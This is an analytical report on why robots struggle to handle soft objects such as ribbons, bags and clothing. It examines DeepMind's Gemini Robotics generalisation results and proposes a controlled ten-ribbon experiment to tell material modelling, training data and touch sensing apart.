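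Results with plastic bags depend heavily on the task. The robot in *SimWeaver* did far better at putting a snack in a bag than ZERITH V2.5 did at fitting a bag into a bin. ZERITH V2.5 succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which matches DeepMind's rate for closing a ziplock bag. To close the zip, the fingers must line up two narrow plastic ridges and squeeze along their whole length, so it isn't clear that a robot good at the other two tasks would do any better than DeepMind's.

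A high success rate in a short test doesn't show that a robot can keep working for hours. A long run, like Physical Intelligence's two hours of uninterrupted laundry folding, shows that the robot can recover from small mistakes, or at least that none of them stopped it. A test of 20 attempts can't show this if a person tidies the table after each one. But a long run reveals little about quality if nobody counts the badly folded shirts. The number of times people stepped in matters just as much, because a robot that needs help twice an hour can't work a night shift alone, even with 99 per cent success.

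Utomo also quotes a roboticist on Hacker News, who wrote that folding T-shirts 90 per cent of the time is easy but that reaching 99 per cent, or folding fast enough for the fabric to swing, is far more complex. An anonymous comment isn't strong evidence, but it fits how rare results like Gobano's are. When others criticised the 36 per cent rate for light bulbs, another commenter replied that language models had recently gone from similar scores to 100 per cent on many tests. That has happened often enough that July's rates are a poor guide to what robots will manage in 2027. But a language model can easily attempt a test millions of times, while each attempt with a ribbon takes a robot a minute or more.

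### What the failures would look like

The three views of why soft objects are difficult imply different kinds of failure. If robots mainly lack good models of materials, a bow-tying robot should fail most at steps where the ribbon behaves unexpectedly, such as when it buckles at the hole instead of going through. It should also fail more with ribbons whose stiffness or friction it has misjudged, and giving it the right values should reduce these failures without new demonstrations.

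If the problem is too little data, the robot should fail more often in situations that were rare in its training, whatever the material. It would cope with slippery satin if it had practised with satin, but get stuck on an ordinary ribbon that started in an unusual position. Its success rate should also keep rising with more practice on the same hardware.

If hands and touch limit reliability, practice should help only up to a point. The remaining failures would be slack half knots, loops that slide out of the fingers, and second loops that don't quite go through. Adding touch sensing should then reduce those failures much more than it reduces mistakes the camera can see.

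DeepMind's figures offer some support for each view but raise problems for two of them. The light bulb result raises a problem for the first. An engineer could describe the bulb's rigid shape and standard thread exactly, yet the robot installed it only 36 per cent of the time. Supporters could fairly reply that the difficulty lies in friction and contact, which are hard to model even for rigid objects, but that would make the problem much broader than soft materials.

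The view that touch is the limit explains the bulb result well, since a person screwing in a bulb feels the thread catch. It explains less well how the gripper, which lacks the SharpaWave's fingertip sensors, scored 89.6 per cent on precise insertion, a task that also depends on contact. The robot may, however, have sensed the force in some other way.

Tests in which the hardware stayed the same support the data view. Google DeepMind compared two generations of its on-device model on robots not included in either model's main training, and the newer one learned faster and reached a significantly higher success rate. Better software was therefore enough to improve results with the same hands. The tests don't show how far such improvements can go, or whether they extend to handling ribbon.

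Another DeepMind test gives a rough idea of how many failures come from the network that controls the robot's movements, called a VLA. ER 2 gave instructions either to a VLA on a real robot or to a person controlling a robot remotely. It completed 60.0 per cent of tasks with the VLA and 74.0 per cent with the person. If the operators used the same robots, the 14-point difference came from their greater skill rather than from the hands or cameras, whether they gained that skill through more practice or a lifetime of feeling objects move. The 26 per cent of tasks that failed with a person in control must have failed because of the instructions, the hardware or the operator's mistakes.

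Utomo interprets the difference as a sign that people compensate for unclear instructions and recover from bad grasps. If so, part of the difference reflects common sense about the task rather than dexterity. The test may not have included any soft objects.

Engineers would have to record where each failed bow went wrong, then repeat the test with a different ribbon, more practice or a sense of touch, to decide between the three views for ribbon. A test the size of the one DeepMind seems to have run in July would be too small. At 40 per cent success, 25 attempts leave 15 failures, an average of fewer than two for each of the eight steps in a bow.

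## Whether the skill carries over to new ribbons, bags and rooms

A robot could tie the same ribbon on the same box 99 times out of 100 and still fail with a different ribbon. To show that it has learned to tie bows in general, it has to succeed with ribbons, boxes and rooms that weren't in its training. Roboticists call this generalisation, and the three views of why soft objects are hard to handle imply different ways of achieving it.

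### Which changes matter

Changes in colour and lighting are the easiest to handle, because the same movements work on a red ribbon as on a blue one. The robot only has to find the ribbon in the camera image. It can still fail to do this if a white ribbon lies on a white lid, or if a lamp makes a bright streak on satin that looks like an edge.

A ribbon's width, stiffness and slipperiness change the movements needed to tie it. Narrowing a ribbon from 25 to 10 millimetres reduces its edgewise stiffness from 10,000 to 1,600 times its flat stiffness, so it behaves a little more like cord. A camera can measure width but not friction, and two ribbons that look identical may need very different grips.

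If the ribbon starts out tangled, the robot has to find an end and free it before the first of the eight steps. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, the shoelace policy's success rate fell by almost half when the laces started out messy.

Box size mainly changes the geometry. One turn of ribbon around a 10-centimetre cube takes 40 centimetres, and one turn around a 30-centimetre cube takes 120. Both hands also have to reach the knot. Google DeepMind's instructions for controlling ALOHA 2 describe a table 80 centimetres wide on which each arm can reach only 10 centimetres past the middle. The arms can therefore work together only in a strip 20 centimetres wide, and the knot may be outside that strip if the box is pushed to one side.

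A different hand needs different motor commands even if the ribbon stays the same. A new instruction may require the same movements, such as a request in Spanish for the same bow, or very different ones, such as a request for a double bow with short tails.

### DeepMind's 2025 tests

Google DeepMind tested how well the first Gemini Robotics model performed under such changes on 85 ALOHA 2 tasks. About a fifth of the tasks were familiar. The others changed the look of the scene, the wording of the instruction or the movements the robot had to make. The testers ran competing models back to back in random order so that a worn motor or a change in daylight wouldn't favour one model.

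The tests of changes in appearance and wording used four lunch-packing tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box and unzipping the lunch bag. The testers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, covered the wooden table with a blue and white cloth, or changed the lighting. They also reworded the instructions, added description or typos to them, or translated them into Spanish.

To test whether movements carried over, DeepMind used six tasks and either moved the objects or replaced them with different versions. In one task, a robot that had learned to fold a small dress had to fold a medium and an extra-small one. The table compares Gemini Robotics with a diffusion policy that the company trained on the same mix of data.

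| Condition | Gemini Robotics | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Lunch tasks, familiar** | 79% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 42% | 25% |
| New table surface | 57% | 14% |
| New lighting | 57% | 29% |
| Rephrased instruction | 57% | 43% |
| More descriptive instruction | 43% | 14% |
| Instruction in Spanish | 43% | 0% |
| Instruction with typing errors | 14% | 14% |
| **Movement tasks, familiar** | 67% | 30% |
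| New positions | 87% | 20% |
| New versions of the object | 29% | 14% |

Gemini Robotics' average score fell from 79 to 50 per cent when the scene looked different and to 39 per cent when the wording changed. New versions of the object seem to have been the hardest change to handle, with a fall from 67 to 29 per cent.

That last comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because the 67 per cent is an average over all six tasks. DeepMind's examples of new positions show toy bricks, a drawer and a banana, while its examples of new objects show a dress, a bottle cap and a zip. New positions are unlikely to have made the first three tasks easier, so their higher score of 87 per cent suggests that they were easier from the start. If they also succeeded 87 per cent of the time in familiar positions, and the two groups counted equally, the other three would have averaged about 47 per cent with familiar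 objects, and the fall would be from 47 to 29.

The tests were also small. The success rates for the four kinds of wording are all close to multiples of one seventh, so there may have been as few as seven attempts at each. One success in seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 51 per cent, so the robot may not do worse with typing errors than with Spanish.

DeepMind also adapted the model to a pair of Franka arms and tested it on four industrial tasks, two of which involved fitting a flexible belt around pulleys. In familiar conditions, Gemini Robotics averaged 74 per cent progress, compared with 71 per cent for a diffusion policy trained separately on each task. When the testers changed the objects or their positions, Gemini Robotics fell to 44 per cent and the diffusion policy to 21 per cent.

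This is some of the best evidence that broad training helps with unfamiliar conditions, because the two policies started out nearly equal. But the progress score is generous, since a robot earned half marks for gripping the rubber belt with both arms even if it never got the belt onto a pulley.

Broad training can also help a robot understand unfamiliar requests. When someone asked for "the Japanese fish delicacy", the original model put the sushi in the lunch box in 45 per cent of attempts. After further training to predict the path of its hands, it succeeded in 73 per cent. Web knowledge could similarly help a robot pick out the satin ribbon, but the robot couldn't learn from it how slippery that particular ribbon is.

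A new home changes several things at once. In DeepMind's tests, the robot kept about 63 per cent of its success rate when the scene looked different and 43 per cent with new versions of the object. If those losses multiplied, a robot that tied a familiar bow 90 per cent of the time would succeed about 25 per cent of the time with a new ribbon in a new room. This figure is only an illustration, because it uses results from the 2025 model and the drop for new objects is exaggerated.

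### What Gemini Robotics 1.5 added

DeepMind tested that kind of combined change six months later. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the next version, describes a benchmark of 230 tasks on ALOHA, the Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The benchmark adds a category called task generalisation, in which the robot must do a new task in a new environment.

On ALOHA, version 1.5 did better than both earlier models in every category, with substantial gains on new instructions, movements and tasks. On the other two robots, DeepMind compared it only with the smaller on-device model, which was trained on less data, and acknowledged that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison. DeepMind left out the original Gemini Robotics model because its versions for those robots were specialised and generalised little beyond variations of their trained tasks.

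It is unconfirmed whether DeepMind trained version 2.5 specifically to tie the ribbon bow. If it did, the skill could be just as narrow, even though the underlying model is broad.

The researchers also tested whether skills carry over between robots by giving each robot tasks that only another robot had practised. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. The model trained on data from all three robots with DeepMind's motion-transfer method did significantly better and completed some of the tasks. Parada (2025) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* that tasks shown only to ALOHA 2 in training also worked on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa.

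Apollo gained the most from other robots' recordings, because it had few of its own. But the motion-transfer method helped Apollo less than it helped the other robots, possibly because a humanoid differs too much from a pair of arms. This may limit how much a five-fingered hand can gain from recordings of grippers tying bows.

DeepMind ran more than 90 per cent of its development tests in simulation, after adjusting the simulator until its tests ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots. Simulation lets engineers try many more objects and rooms. For ribbon, though, the ranking could depend on how well the simulator reproduces friction and creasing, so tests on real robots would matter more.

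### What DeepMind says about version 2.5

DeepMind makes broad claims about its robots' ability to handle unfamiliar situations. The product page accompanying Parada's November announcement says Gemini Robotics 2.5 can complete "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks", and the company's overview of its robot models refers to robots that "figure out new situations on the fly". In July, DeepMind's product page for Gemini Robotics 2 went further, claiming the model could do a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before".

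The general claim that the robot can do tasks it wasn't trained on is consistent with WIRED's report that complex tasks still needed specific training, if the untrained tasks are simple ones, such as putting an unfamiliar cup on a shelf. Tying a bow is much harder, so the claim is weak evidence that the robot could tie one with any ribbon.

No source cited here gives a success rate for version 2.5 with an unfamiliar ribbon, bag or room. Its evaluation covered more than 200 tasks, but the number involving objects new to the robot is unconfirmed. A single demonstration can't show whether the skill carries over unless viewers know which ribbons the robot practised with.

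### Bags, cable and clothes in other laboratories

Other groups have tested new soft objects with mixed results. The bag-opening robot SLIP-Bagging succeeded exactly as often with new bags as with familiar ones. With 24 attempts on each, the true success rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points, but the result is still encouraging.

The robot probably handled new bags because it tested and corrected every grasp, so it didn't need their thickness in advance. A robot tying a bow could similarly test whether the half knot holds by giving it a short tug.

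The cable-routing robot in *SILO* succeeded 17 percentage points less often with a thicker HDMI cable, though the difference could be due to chance.

Clothes seem harder. Every type of policy in *ClothDojo* had trouble with unfamiliar garments, although Physical Intelligence's robot still folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

These results don't give a single figure for how much a robot's performance drops with a new object. The drop seems to depend on whether the object requires a different movement and whether the robot can detect this in time.

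### What each view expects

If robots mainly need better models of soft materials, a new ribbon should cause little trouble once the model includes its width, stiffness and friction. The robot should fail mostly with ribbons that behave in ways the model leaves out. A ribbon with wired edges, for example, stays bent, so a model of springy ribbon would predict the wrong shape.

Supporters of the data view expect a policy trained on a wide range of ribbons to handle new ones without any measurement. By practising with many widths, the policy can learn how its movements should change with width, and a new ribbon will usually fall between familiar ones. DeepMind's dress test was a difficult case for this view because the robot had learned on one size and then had to fold a larger and a smaller one, with no examples of how folding changes with size.

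Experience is less useful if two ribbons look the same but behave differently, because the policy has to choose a grip before it can tell them apart.

Touch could reveal that a ribbon is unusually slippery as soon as the robot picks it up, before it first crosses the ends. If so, touch should help most with slippery ribbons that look familiar, and hardly at all when only the colour changes.

### A test with ten ribbons

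Engineers could separate these predictions by testing one robot, with the same hand and cameras throughout, on ten ribbons it has never handled:

- Four white ribbons of the same width, covering every combination of stiff or soft and slippery or rough.
- Two that differ from a training ribbon only in colour, and two that differ from it only in width.
- One with wire in its edges and one that is nearly transparent.

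The robot would tie each of the ten new ribbons on a small, a medium and a large box, with and without touch sensing, starting with the ribbon either neatly laid out or tangled. Ten attempts at each combination make 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 attempts. Testing the training ribbon in the same way would add 120 attempts and show how much the success rate falls with new ribbons.

To measure how much touch helps, the engineers should train a second policy on the same recordings with the touch data removed. Cutting the touch signal to the first policy could be misleading, because that policy may have come to depend on it.

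Turning touch on and off tests only one of the three views, so testing the other two on the four white ribbons requires three more policies, all without touch. One would learn from the same number of demonstrations as the main policy, but with many more kinds of ribbon. The other two would practise in the same simulator, and only one would receive each ribbon's measured stiffness and friction. At 240 attempts per policy, this adds 720 attempts, for a total of 2,040. If each attempt took three minutes including the reset, one robot would need 102 hours to complete them all.

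The engineers should set the rules before they start. Each attempt could last up to two minutes and use a fresh length of ribbon. The robot could retry within that time, but no one could help it. The order of attempts should be random. Someone who sees only the finished box would check for a reef bow with even loops and tug each loop with a fixed force. The engineers would publish every attempt, including the step where each failure began.

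| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Measured stiffness and friction greatly improve success on the white ribbons | Better models of soft materials |
| Practice with more kinds of ribbon removes most of the fall in success | More varied demonstrations and practice |
| Touch helps much more with slippery ribbons than with rough ones | Tactile sensing |
| Every policy still fails at the second loop | A more precise or differently shaped hand |

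With 240 attempts per policy, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between two policies. It could reliably detect that touch helps more with slippery ribbon than with rough only if the benefit differed by at least about 26 points, because each of the four groups would contain just 120 attempts.

If touch sensing and measured friction improve success on the same ribbons by about the same amount, the robot's problem was probably that it didn't know how slippery the ribbon was. A company could then choose the cheaper remedy. A factory that uses one ribbon all year could measure its friction once, but a robot in a home would have to feel each new ribbon.
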